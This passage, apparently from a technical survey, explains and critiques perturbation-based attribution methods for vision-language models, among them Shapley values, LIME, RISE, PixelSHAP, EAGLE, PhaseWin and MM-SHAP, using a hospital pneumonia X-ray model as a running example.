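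Their correction, MCal, takes the model's logits *z* for a masked input and computes *Wz* + *b*. They fit *W* and *b* so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the model's answer for the complete input, and they leave the model itself unchanged. They tested MCal on medical images (including chest X-rays), medical questions and tables, and it often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. On brain scans, it also improved explanations from LIME and SHAP. None of the tests combined images with text.

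MCal has a drawback that the results don't show. During fitting, it learns to restore the original answer even when the mask has removed the evidence for it. Since it receives only the logits, it can't distinguish this case from one where the model merely reacted to black squares, and it applies the same correction to both. The resulting explanation also describes the corrected model, not the one the hospital uses. Sridhar and colleagues note that some commercial language models don't return the logits that MCal needs.

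When a model answers in text, an unnatural input can lead it to describe things that aren't there. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) gives the example of a scene with chickens near a fence. When the chickens were blurred or masked, the model described nonexistent dogs or cows. An analyst who measured only how much the answer changed would attribute the whole change to the chickens' absence, even though the blur or mask itself may have caused part of it.

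### One region, two references

Suppose the hospital's model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.95. An analyst covers the hazy patch with a flat grey square, and the probability falls to 0.93. She then has a generative model paint clear lung over the same area, and the probability falls to 0.40. The first result suggests that the region hardly matters, and the second suggests that the diagnosis depends on it.

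Both measurements can be right, because they test different things. The grey square tests whether the model still answers "pneumonia" when this area is flat and grey. Haze on an X-ray is also pale and fairly featureless, so the model may treat the square as more haze. The painted version tests whether the model would give the same answer if this part of the lung looked healthy. That is closer to what the doctor wants to know, as long as the generator drew healthy lung and didn't also move a rib or the edge of the heart.

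If the analyst hadn't asked for clear lung, the generator would have filled the gap based on its surroundings. If the lung looked diseased elsewhere, the generator might have drawn the haze again. The probability would then barely change, and the analyst could correctly conclude that the patch adds little information beyond the rest of the image.

As a control, she could put the same grey square on X-rays with clear lungs. If the probability of pneumonia rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the square itself acts as evidence of disease and the first result is useless. As a second control, she could inpaint an equally large area of healthy lung in the original X-ray. If that lowers the probability about as much, the drop to 0.40 probably comes more from inpainting than from the haze. In either case, "replacing the patch with clear lung lowered the probability to 0.40" is a better report than "the patch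 was important".

### Reducing the output to one number

For a classifier, the simplest score is the logit of the original answer *a*:

*S* = *z*ₐ(*v*′, *t*′)

A logit can be misleading on its own, because the probability of an answer also depends on the logits of the other answers. If an edit raises the logit for "pneumonia" by 1 and the logit for "heart failure" by 3, "pneumonia" may become less likely even though its logit went up.

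The log-odds of the original answer take the rivals into account:

*S* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Cohen-Wang and colleagues score each edit using the log-odds of the original answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of that answer after the edit. They use log-odds because they fit a linear model to the results, and log-odds can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The choice affects which edits look important. A fall from 0.95 to 0.70 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.35 are both 0.25 in probability, but in log-odds the first is 2.10 and the second is 1.02.

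When the answer is a sentence, the analyst can track the summed log-probability of its original wording. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide that sum by ℓ, the number of tokens in the original answer *y*:

*S* = (1/ℓ) Σₖ log *p*(*y*ₖ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁, *v*′, *t*′)

(They work with text alone, so the formula here adds the image.) Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

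Chen and colleagues add up plain probabilities for whichever tokens the user selects. If *V* is the set of all image regions and *R* a subset of it, they compute one score with only *R* visible and another with *R* removed:

*S*_keep(*R*) = Σₖ *p*(*y*ₖ | *R*, *t*, earlier tokens)

*S*_remove(*R*) = Σₖ [1 − *p*(*y*ₖ | *V* without *R*, *t*, earlier tokens)]

The objective adds two scores, so it favours regions that are enough to produce the answer and whose removal makes the answer less likely. Plain probabilities keep any single token from changing either score by more than 1, whereas with logarithms a token that falls from 0.9 to 0.001 contributes 6.8 before averaging and can outweigh all the others.

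Scores of this type can understate the effect of an edit because the model receives the earlier tokens of the original answer along with the edited input. If that answer was "hazy patch in the right lower lung, consistent with pneumonia", the word "pneumonia" may stay likely after the analyst covers the patch, because the supplied text still mentions the patch. Scoring "hazy patch" as well would show the effect of covering it.

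If the interface returns only text, the analyst can compare the new response *y*′ with the original one. Goldshmidt and Cafagna and colleagues both convert each response into an embedding *E* with a separate model and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

*S* = cos(*E*(*y*), *E*(*y*′))

Scoring the similarity between the original response and the new one works with almost any commercial model, but it doesn't specifically measure whether they agree on the diagnosis. "Pneumonia in the right lung" and "no pneumonia in the right lung" share most of their words and may get a high similarity score, while rewording a response without changing the diagnosis can lower the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues include a score that might handle negation better, in which another model estimates whether the original response implies the new one.

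| Score | Access needed | Affected by random sampling? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the original answer | Raw scores for the classes | No |
| Log-odds of the original answer | Its probability after every edit | No |
| Fixed answer, token by token | Probabilities for any chosen tokens | No |
| Similarity of responses | Text only | Yes |

A list of only the most likely tokens may not be enough to compute the second and third scores, because the original answer can drop off the list after an edit.

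Monteiro Paes and colleagues checked how much the choice of score matters for summaries and question answering. Rankings from the log-probability score clearly differed from those of the text-only scores. The log-probability score was also the most robust when they judged explanations by several measures, so they recommend it wherever log-probabilities are available. Among the text-only scores, a similarity measure, BERTScore, came closest to it. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought BERTScore explained the model better, and the researchers conclude that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. That conclusion is too strong because, as they acknowledge, the survey measured how plausible the explanations seemed, not necessarily how faithful they were to the model.

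### Noise from sampled answers

When a model picks its words partly at random, a text-only score can change for the same input. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyzes how this affects Shapley values, which normally add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score for an empty one. The proof relies on each subset of parts having a single score, which is added once and subtracted once and so cancels out. If the analyst queries the model again each time a subset's score is needed, the two scores may differ and the sum can be wrong.

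Naudot and colleagues show that storing the first result for each subset and reusing it makes the sum exact again. But each stored result is still one random draw, so the individual values may be as far off as before. Shapley values also guarantee a zero for any part that never changes the score. With sampled answers, a part that the model ignores will usually appear to change the score a little, and so will get some credit or blame.

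Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise but requires many more queries. If the similarity score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two averages of *n* queries each has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/*n*). To detect an effect of 0.05 at two standard errors, the analyst needs 32 queries for each version of the input. Testing 16 squares of one X-ray one at a time takes 17 versions, counting the original, or 544 queries.

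She could turn off random sampling if the vendor allows it, but the hospital's system may have used sampling when it made the decision. Random sampling doesn't affect scores based on the probability of a fixed answer, because the model computes those probabilities before it picks a word.

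## Finding the image regions and words that matter

Suppose the hospital's model answers "pneumonia" whenever the X-ray or the note indicates it, and for this patient both do. An analyst replaces the X-ray with a blank image, and the answer stays the same because the note is enough. She restores the X-ray and deletes the note, and the answer still doesn't change. Both parts score zero, even though the model wouldn't have answered "pneumonia" without at least one of them.

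Testing parts of the input by removing them one at a time takes little compute, but it undercounts evidence that appears twice and overcounts evidence that works only in combination. For example, if the model needs both the X-ray and the note to reach a diagnosis, removing either one changes the answer, so each gets full credit for the same diagnosis.

### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. To apply it to a model, the analyst replaces every part of the input with its reference and then restores the parts one by one. Each part gets credit for the change in the score when she restores it. That change depends on the order, so she averages each part's credit over all possible orders.

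The score is 1 if the model answers "pneumonia" and 0 otherwise. In the first case above, if she restores the X-ray first, the X-ray gets 1 and the note gets 0. If she restores the note first, the note gets 1 and the X-ray gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets one half.

For an input with *M* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_R (*r*! (*M* − *r* − 1)! / *M*!) × (*S*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *S*(*R*))

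The sum runs over every set *R* of parts that leaves out *i*. Each *R* has *r* parts, and *S*(*R*) is the score when only those parts are intact. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *R* come before *i*.

Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" if the input contains the hazy patch, or if it contains both the letters in the corner and the fever. The three parts can be restored in six orders. Restoring the patch changes the answer to "pneumonia" in four of them, and restoring the letters or the fever does so in one order each, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Removing one part at a time would have given all three a value of zero.

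Cafagna and colleagues list three properties of Shapley values. The values add up to the whole change in the score (efficiency), parts that always make the same difference get the same value (symmetry), and a part that never changes the score gets zero (dummy). Shapley proved that no other rule has these three properties and a fourth, additivity, which means that if one score is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs. Additivity is useful for answers of several tokens because, when the score is a log-probability, each part's value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the individual tokens.

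Shapley values don't show how the parts work together. The X-ray and the note each get half the credit whether the model needs both or either one is enough. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to look at the separate scores. With the note alone, the model answers "pneumonia" if either input is enough, but not if it needs both.

The exact formula needs a score for every combination of parts, which takes 65,536 queries for an X-ray divided into 16 squares. The analyst can estimate the values with fewer queries by restoring the squares in a random order, recording how much each one changes the score, and repeating with new random orders. Using 100 orders takes 1,502 queries, with 15 for the partly restored images in each order and one each for the fully blank and complete X-rays. If a square's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.2, its estimated value has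 a standard error of 0.02.

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, gets the same values from a regression. It fits a sum of one number per part to the scores of many combinations and gives a combination with *r* of the *M* parts intact the weight

(*M* − 1) / (C(*M*, *r*) × *r* × (*M* − *r*))

where C(*M*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* parts. With 16 squares, an image with one square missing has a weight of 1/16, and an image with half of them missing has a weight of about 0.00002. Cafagna and colleagues therefore skip random sampling and query the combinations with the highest weights first. Their errors were orders of magnitude smaller than with random sampling, but they only tried budgets of at least an eighth of all combinations. For 16 squares that is 8,192 queries, so the result says little about what happens with a few hundred.

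### LIME and RISE

KernelSHAP builds on LIME, a method from 2016. The two differ mainly in how they weight altered copies of the input. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original, which makes its linear fit local.

The choice of weights can decide LIME's result. In the case where either the X-ray or the note is enough, weighting all four possible inputs equally gives the X-ray and the note coefficients of one half each. If the copy with both parts removed gets very little weight because it is far from the original, both coefficients shrink towards zero, which is the same misleading result as removing one part at a time.

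RISE, from 2018, covers the image with random masks, records the score for each masked image, and gives every pixel the average score of the images in which it was visible. It doesn't fit a model of its own. A pixel that has no effect still gets the overall average, so only differences between pixels are meaningful. The random masks also make the map noisy, so researchers often run several thousand of them for one image.

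### PixelSHAP and its words-only predecessor

Goldshmidt's PixelSHAP applies Shapley values to whole objects in an image and needs only the model's text output. It builds on TokenSHAP, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) designed for the words of a prompt.

PixelSHAP first uses one model to detect the objects in an image and another to trace their outlines. It hides each object on its own and then some random combinations of objects. It sends each altered image to the model being explained, along with the original question, and measures how similar the new response is to the original response. It then estimates each object's contribution from these similarities.

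Goldshmidt gives the Shapley formula for the last step, but also writes that the method needs only slightly more queries than there are objects. That is too few to compute the formula, so the scores depend on the shortcut used instead. TokenSHAP takes the average similarity of all responses for which a word was present and subtracts the average for those for which it was absent.

This difference is not a Shapley value. Even with all eight combinations, it would be 0.75 for the patch, 0.25 for the letters and 0.25 for the fever, which add up to 1.25 instead of 1. The ranking is still right, and Horovicz and Goldshmidt rescale the values afterwards. But if the program removes only one part at a time, the original problem returns. With the X-ray and the note, it would compare the response to the X-ray alone with the response to the note alone and give each part a zero, because both responses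 are "pneumonia".

Goldshmidt defends the shortcut by citing TokenSHAP for a 92% correlation between masking single parts and exact Shapley values. The correlation would be high for prompts in which each word matters separately, but it is weak support for using the shortcut on inputs that contain the same evidence twice. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's experiment, a few random combinations added more noise than accuracy. The estimates improved only once the program sampled about 40% of all combinations, which is about 50 queries for seven objects but more than 26,000 for 16.

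TokenSHAP was also tested on prompts with random words inserted, to see whether it would rank those words low. On average, it scored the real words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. A method that assigned scores at random showed a difference of 0.017, where one would expect none, so a good part of TokenSHAP's result could be noise.

Goldshmidt evaluated PixelSHAP on questions about photographs. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each of which required attention to one object, and named that object. Goldshmidt then measured how often PixelSHAP ranked the named object first.

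| Model explained | Named object ranked first |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.8% |
| Always choosing the most central object | 37.5% |
| Always choosing the largest object | 22.7% |

Goldshmidt claims a gain of 23 to 30 percentage points over choosing the central object "across models". The gain was that large for the two commercial models, but it was about 15 points for Llama and 12 for LLaVA. Choosing the central or largest object is also a weak baseline, since neither rule takes the question into account.

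More importantly, the test measures whether PixelSHAP finds the object that a model *should* use. If LLaVA based its answer on the background, a faithful explanation would point to the background and count as an error. Goldshmidt concludes from the table that more capable models attend more precisely to relevant objects, but the scores could also differ because the explanations are more accurate for some models than for others.

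The method took between 15 and 74 seconds per image, mostly depending on the speed of the model.

An analyst who already suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can start there. *Hide and Seek* uses a vision-language model to find the images in a collection that show a given concept, then masks the concept in each one. The hospital could use this to measure how much the letters in the corner matter across a year of X-rays, provided that the vision-language model can recognise them.

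### EAGLE

Chen and colleagues' EAGLE searches for the regions that do best on the sum of *S*_keep and *S*_remove, the two scores described earlier. They call them the insight score and the necessity score. For a single token with probability *p*, the objective for a set of regions *R* out of all regions *V* is

*F*(*R*) = *p*(only *R* visible) + 1 − *p*(*V* without *R*)

The program divides the image into 64 regions. It computes *F* for each region on its own and keeps the best one. It then tries adding each of the other 63 to it, keeps the best addition, and continues until it has ranked all the regions. This is called a greedy search because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. The heat map is based on how much *F* changes with each addition.

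The two scores help when evidence appears twice. Suppose the X-ray shows haze in both lungs, and either patch is enough for the model to answer "pneumonia". The first patch raises *F* from 0 to 1 because it is sufficient on its own. Adding the second raises *F* to 2 because only removing both patches changes the answer. An irrelevant region adds nothing, so the two patches rank highest.

With three such patches, the search can fail. Adding the first raises *F* to 1. Adding the second leaves *F* unchanged because the third is still in the image when the program removes the other two, so the search can't yet distinguish the second patch from an empty corner of the X-ray.

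Greedy searches have a well-known guarantee when the objective is submodular, meaning that each addition is worth less the more one already has. Chen and colleagues say that submodular functions inspired their objective, but that it may not be submodular itself. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *PhaseWin* that it is submodular only in the trivial case where every region contributes a fixed amount. This is because *F* for a set and *F* for all the remaining regions always add up to 2, so if gains shrank for one, they would have to grow for the other. In the three-patch example, the third patch is worth more than the second. EAGLE therefore lacks the guarantee, though it may still work well in practice.

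The program tries *N* regions in the first round, *N* − 1 in the second and so on, so it scores ½*N*² + ½*N* sets in total. For 64 regions, that is 2,080 sets. Each set needs two queries, one with only its regions visible and one with them removed, which makes about 4,160 queries. Gu and colleagues measured an average of 4,169.

Using fewer regions would avoid most of this work. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues on one model, going from 36 regions to 64 raised the number of sets from 666 to 2,080. The result on one of their two main tests improved slightly, from 0.687 to 0.701, and the other didn't improve.

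EAGLE also estimates whether a word in the answer depends on the image. It restores the ranked regions one by one and, at each step, adds to a total how far the word's probability is above its lowest value. If the word follows from the rest of the sentence, its probability should stay flat and the total should be close to zero. But the formula takes the lowest value only from images with at least one region restored. If the top region alone is enough to make a word likely, the probability is high from the first step and stays flat, so the total is again close to zero even though the word depends entirely on the image. Including the fully blank image when finding the lowest value would fix this.

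### Insertion and deletion tests

Chen and colleagues judge a ranking by two standard tests. The insertion test starts from a blank image, restores the regions from most to least important, and averages the probability of the original answer after each step. A good ranking gets a high average because the answer becomes likely early. The deletion test starts from the full image and removes the regions in the same order, so a good ranking gets a low average.

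Suppose an X-ray is split into four equal regions, which are hidden and then restored one at a time in ranked order. If the ranking puts the hazy patch first, the probability of "pneumonia" might be 0.80, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95 after each step, an average of 0.895. If it puts the patch last, the probabilities might be 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.95, an average of 0.33.

On captions from LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model, the results were:

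| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 16 GB | 258 s |
| IGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 48 GB | 36 s |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 37 GB | 15 s |

LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ both use gradients. EAGLE did better on both the insertion and deletion tests, but the comparison was not very demanding. A random ranking should get about the same score on average for insertion as for deletion, because both tests show the model random sets of regions of every size. LLaVA-CAM's two scores are almost identical, so by this measure its ranking was no better than chance. It also did no better than chance when Chen and colleagues counted only the words that clearly depended on the image.

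Gradient methods need extra memory because they keep intermediate results for a backward pass through the network. But much of the difference in the table comes from how the programs were written. In the TRACE paper, Gu and colleagues reduced LLaVA-CAM's memory use on this model from 37.1 to 16.3 GB and IGOS++'s from 93.9 to 18.9 GB. So EAGLE's lower memory use is a weak reason to choose it.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the highest point on the map fell on the object that a caption word named. On LLaVA-1.5, it did in 78% of cases for EAGLE, 56% for IGOS++ and 12% for LLaVA-CAM. On questions about images, EAGLE's lead in the insertion test was much smaller (0.796 against 0.776 for LLaVA-CAM). They attribute this to the answers depending more on language and reasoning than on the picture.

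The maps can help diagnose specific errors. In one photograph, a fork partly covered a spoon, and the model InternVL3.5 said there was no spoon. The search showed that removing the head of the fork was enough for the model to recognise the spoon. A user could learn from this that the model has trouble with overlapping objects, though one photograph doesn't show how often.

EAGLE works without gradients but needs the probability of the original answer after every edit. Chen and colleagues tested it only on open models.

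### Searching with fewer queries

Much of EAGLE's computation goes into rescoring regions that hardly matter. PhaseWin, by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, avoids most of this rescoring. It scores all the remaining regions once and accepts the best one. It then drops regions whose gain is a tiny fraction of the best one's, sets aside the middling ones, and rescores only the most promising before accepting more of them. When the gains become too small, it starts again with the regions it set aside.

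They compared it with EAGLE's greedy search on captions that Qwen2.5-VL 3B wrote for 275 photographs:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.561 | 0.509 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.641 | 0.437 | 4,169 |
| PhaseWin | 0.635 | 0.452 | 1,413 |

PhaseWin used about a third of the queries and lost little accuracy. The loss was larger for one version of CLIP, where the insertion score fell from 0.653 to 0.598. Gu and colleagues also prove that the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of regions, rather than its square. The proof assumes that the evidence in an image falls into a limited number of blocks, and that once the search has picked a region from a block, the other regions in that block add little. Three patches that can each replace the others violate this kind of assumption.

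TRACE saves queries by looking for the best set of regions of a fixed size instead of ranking them all. The number of queries doesn't have to grow with the number of regions, but the analyst has to choose the set's size in advance. TRACE took about 16 seconds per image with Qwen2.5-VL and 22 seconds with LLaVA. When Gu and colleagues used its result as the starting point for a full greedy search, they saved few queries. In one test with Qwen2.5-VL, the count fell from 4,150 to 3,980.

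*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a second network in advance to produce the maps, so a new image needs no search. The method is for vision models, and because its training objective has to be differentiable, it probably requires gradients from the model it explains. If so, an analyst with only query access couldn't train the second network herself.

Whether the number of queries matters depends on the purpose. If a vendor charged one cent per query, a full greedy search on one X-ray would cost about $42, and PhaseWin about $14. Either is affordable for a disputed diagnosis, but the greedy search would cost about $42,000 for a review of 1,000 past cases, so it would be better to test a few chosen regions in every case.

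### Long answers

EAGLE took over four minutes per caption, even though Chen and colleagues asked for captions of no more than 20 words. Shen (2025) argues in *GLIMPSE* that masking the input is impractical for long, free-form answers because the number of model runs grows with image resolution and text length.

How much a longer answer slows the analysis depends on what the interface returns. If it returns probabilities for a fixed answer, the model can score all the answer's tokens in a single run. The number of runs depends on how many regions the analyst chose, and a longer answer only makes each run slower. With text-only access, the model has to write a new answer for every altered image. Since it writes one token at a time, a 400-word report takes roughly 20 times as long to write as a 20-word caption.

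Making a separate map for each word takes more computation with a greedy search, because the best next region may differ from word to word. With RISE or KernelSHAP, the analyst can reuse the same altered images for every word by keeping the original caption fixed and saving the probabilities of all its tokens. A separate run of KernelSHAP for each token is therefore unnecessary, although Cafagna and colleagues write that explaining a caption token by token requires one.

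GLIMPSE, Shen's own method, needs one backward pass for each token of the answer, so longer answers also take more compute. Because it uses attention weights and gradients, it can't replace these methods for someone who has only query access, although Shen calls it "model-agnostic".

Answers that include written reasoning are harder to explain than long answers in general, because the words already written can keep the final answer likely after an edit, as "hazy patch" did for "pneumonia". In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the evidence was an officer's cap. A method that traced only direct influence on the answer ranked the cap 164th among 176 pieces of the image. Including influence that passed through the words of the reasoning raised it to second.

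Yuan and colleagues trace these paths using the model's attention and other internal values. An analyst who can only query the model can score the reasoning together with the answer. She could also have the model generate new reasoning after each edit, but then the reasoning may change because of random sampling alone.

They also found that when a method ranks image pieces and words in one list, the words tend to outrank the image pieces. In one case, the model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing methods placed no image pieces in the top ten, and option letters and punctuation took many of those places. These methods use the model's internal signals, but an analyst who can only query the model faces a related problem. If she cuts the X-ray into 64 regions and the note into eight phrases, covering any single region may barely change the output, even if the X-ray as a whole decides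 the answer. She can check for this by adding up the values for each modality, which works for Shapley values because they share the same units.

Yuan and colleagues report that their method had better insertion and deletion results than seven others on six sets of visual reasoning questions. None of the seven was a region search like EAGLE or PhaseWin, so the comparison doesn't show that internal signals work better than a thorough search with queries.

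### Judging a masking method by a masking test

EAGLE looks for regions that make the answer likely when only they are visible and unlikely when they are removed. The insertion and deletion tests used to evaluate it measure almost the same two things. In the PhaseWin paper, Gu and colleagues call greedy search "highly aligned" with the tests and regard this as a strength, but it also means that a good score comes partly from searching for what the tests measure.

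An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how closely the method follows the test. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, they ran EAGLE with each half of its objective separately:

| Objective | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Insight score only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity score only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

The insight score accounts for nearly all of the insertion result, and the necessity score for nearly all of the deletion result. The paper presents this as evidence that the two scores complement each other. They do, but the results would look the same if the search had only learned to do well on these tests. *Learn to Rank* goes further and trains its network directly on approximations of both tests.

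The high repair rates for TRACE have a similar explanation. Its repair procedure, taken from EAGLE, searches for regions that favour the correct answer and then checks whether the model gives that answer. A 94% rate means the search nearly always found a masked image on which the model was right. This doesn't establish that the hidden regions caused the original mistake, and the procedure only works if someone already knows the correct answer.

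For their image classifiers, Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which the greedy search doesn't optimise. It measures whether the total importance of a random set of regions predicts how much the score falls when that set is removed. On one version of CLIP, greedy search scored far higher than a simple gradient map in the insertion test (0.824 against 0.440) but slightly lower on μ-fidelity (0.174 against 0.188). The comparison is a little unfair to greedy search, which is designed to rank regions, not to give each an exact importance. Still, someone who saw only the insertion scores would overestimate how much better its explanations are.

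The insertion score is still informative if the analyst wants to know which few regions are enough to reproduce an answer, but the result applies only to the reference she used to replace hidden regions. If the model reacts oddly to grey squares, a search that hides regions with them can produce a ranking that exploits the reaction, and a test that uses the same squares will give that ranking a high score. She can reduce this problem by ranking the regions with grey squares and then testing the ranking with blurring or inpainting.

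Planting a cue provides a more independent check. The hospital could add the portable machine's letters to X-rays that lack them and keep the cases where this alone changes the answer to "pneumonia". The letters made the difference in those cases, so a good method should rank them at or near the top.

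## Measuring what each modality adds and whether they are combined

A heat map may show that the hazy patch and the word "fever" both raised the score for pneumonia. It doesn't show whether the patch's effect on the score depended on the word, or whether the model gave each a fixed weight and added them up. If the model only adds, the word "fever" raises the score by the same amount for every X-ray, including one that shows only a broken rib.

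To measure what each modality adds and whether the model combines them, an analyst can treat the whole image as one part of the input and the whole text as the other, which leaves only four combinations to score.

### One score, three effects

Let *S*(*I*, *T*) be the score with both inputs intact, *S*(*I*) the score with only the image, *S*(*T*) the score with only the text, and *S*(∅) the score when references replace both. The split is

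image effect = *S*(*I*) − *S*(∅)

text effect = *S*(*T*) − *S*(∅)

interaction = *S*(*I*, *T*) − *S*(*I*) − *S*(*T*) + *S*(∅)

If the model only added the two effects, its score with both inputs would be *S*(∅) plus those effects, or *S*(*I*) + *S*(*T*) − *S*(∅). The interaction is the actual score, *S*(*I*, *T*), minus this prediction. The two effects and the interaction always add up to the total change in the score, *S*(*I*, *T*) − *S*(∅).

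Here is the split for two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both inputs | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Score with the image only | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Score with the text only | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Score with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Image effect | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Text effect | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Interaction | 1.5 | 0 |

Model A gains 1.5 from having the image and text together, on top of what each adds alone. Model B only adds their separate contributions. Shapley values don't distinguish the two models because these values give half of the interaction to each modality, as Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Modality Decides?*. For model A, the image gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 and the text gets 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, the same as for model B. The shares for both models are therefore 36% image and 64% text.

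The sign of the interaction also matters. Suppose the score is 1 when the hospital's model answers "pneumonia" and 0 otherwise. If the model needs both the X-ray and the note to give that answer, both effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. If either input is enough, both effects are 1 and the interaction is −1, because the second input adds nothing once the model has the first.

A model can have an interaction under one score function and none under another. Suppose the log-odds of "pneumonia" are −4 with neither input, −1 with either one alone and 2 with both. Each input adds 3 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88, and on that scale the interaction is 0.36. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same model combines its inputs without either being wrong. They would need to compare their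 score functions and references first.

### Text and image shares

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measure how much a model uses each modality without separating out the interaction. They divide the image into patches and the text into tokens, estimate a Shapley value φ for every part, and add up the absolute values for each modality:

text share = Σ|φ| over the text / (Σ|φ| over the text + Σ|φ| over the image)

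The rest is attributed to the image. The method replaces missing words with a mask token and missing patches with zeros. It matches the number of patches to the length of the text, which usually gives 16 patches. For *p* parts, it samples 2*p* + 1 random combinations, so 32 parts take 65 queries.

They applied this to CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF trained for different tasks. All but CLIP mix image and text in their later layers. The main test was VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct caption and a slightly wrong one. For the correct captions, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for the versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies disagreed about which modality models lean towards, and these results suggest that it depends on the model.

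The text share also depends on the input. When LXMERT judged whether a photograph matched a caption, the text share was 35.5% for correct captions and 62.8% for captions taken from other photographs. A single figure for LXMERT's use of text would not show this difference.

MM-SHAP uses absolute values, so each modality's share measures how much its tokens affect the prediction, not whether they support the answer. If one image patch raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the image contributes 0.6 to the calculation even though the two effects cancel. Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values because they wanted to know whether the model uses a token, whichever way it pushes the prediction.

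Taking absolute values also stops sampling errors from cancelling. Suppose a model ignores the image and uses only one of 16 words, which has a Shapley value of 0.5. If every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, each unused patch or word gets an absolute value of about 0.04 on average. The 16 patches then add up to 0.64 and the text to 1.10, which gives a text share of 63% instead of 100%. Averaging over a dataset doesn't remove this bias, because the absolute values are all positive. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the number of samples has little effect on dataset averages because errors average out, but that is true only of signed errors. With equal numbers of patches and tokens, the errors pull the result towards 50%, so some of the models that look balanced may not be.

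Hasić and colleagues compared each modality's share with a known answer. They paired an image of coloured digits, which stood for one number, with a text record containing another, and trained a classifier to report only the number in the image. MM-SHAP ranked the image above the text for only 28% of 100 inputs. For a classifier trained to report the number in the text, MM-SHAP was right for 97%. InterSHAP, which measures the interaction separately, was right for every input in both tests. Hasić and colleagues designed the tests to evaluate their own method, CMA, which was also right for every input. Sampling errors alone probably don't explain MM-SHAP's result, because with equal numbers of image and text parts they should pull the shares towards 50%, not past it.

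### Generative models and their text shares

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended MM-SHAP to models that generate their answers as text. Each part of the input has a separate Shapley value for every output token, so they rescale the values for each token until their absolute values add up to 1, average them over the answer, and then compute each modality's share as before.

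They tested four models on 100 questions from VQA, a set of questions about photographs:

| Model | Text share when answering |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% |
| BakLLaVA | 87% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% |

They conclude that the models are "heavily text-centric". But a text share of 97% doesn't mean that a model hardly uses the picture. The text includes the question, which specifies what to answer, so even a model that based every answer on the photograph would change its output a great deal if words such as "what colour" were removed. The prompt's other instructions count as text too.

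Parcalabescu and Frank made much the same objection to a different measurement in their 2022 paper. LXMERT's accuracy on VQA fell to 31% without the image and to 8% without the question, and they wrote that these drops reveal more about the task than about the model. The objection also applies to their own shares.

The reported text share was even higher on a version of GQA, another set of questions about photographs, that is balanced to make shortcuts in language less useful. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a high text share reveals such shortcuts, because one would then expect the share to be lower on the balanced version.

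Comparing two tasks on the same images avoids part of the problem. The text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers than when they gave them. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as a sign of inconsistency, though an explanation may need to describe more of the image than a one-word answer does.

All four models have about 7 billion parameters, and the newest dates from August 2024, so the figures may not hold for current systems. Hasić and colleagues tested a newer commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. When they used edited inputs as references, the interaction between image and text accounted for 28% to 38% of the total, depending on the length of the case description. Two-way shares would have divided this interaction between the image and the text.

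### Measuring reliance by lost accuracy

An older measure, the Perceptual Score (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021), is the normalised drop in accuracy when a modality's influence is removed. In practice, one replaces each image, or each text, with a random one from the dataset. If the hospital's model is right for 90% of patients but only 70% when it receives other patients' X-rays, the drop before normalisation is 20 percentage points. The score can be negative, because a modality sometimes makes the model less accurate.

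An accuracy-based measure gave LXMERT scores of 32.5 for images and 41.6 for text on VQA, which suggests that the model relies more on text. MM-SHAP gave it a text share of 51.5% on the same task, close to an even split. The two measure different things, and Parcalabescu and Frank prefer their own, MM-SHAP, because accuracy can miss a modality's influence. For example, if a model misreads an X-ray and gives a wrong diagnosis, it will probably also give a wrong diagnosis for a random X-ray, so accuracy doesn't change even though the original X-ray caused the error.

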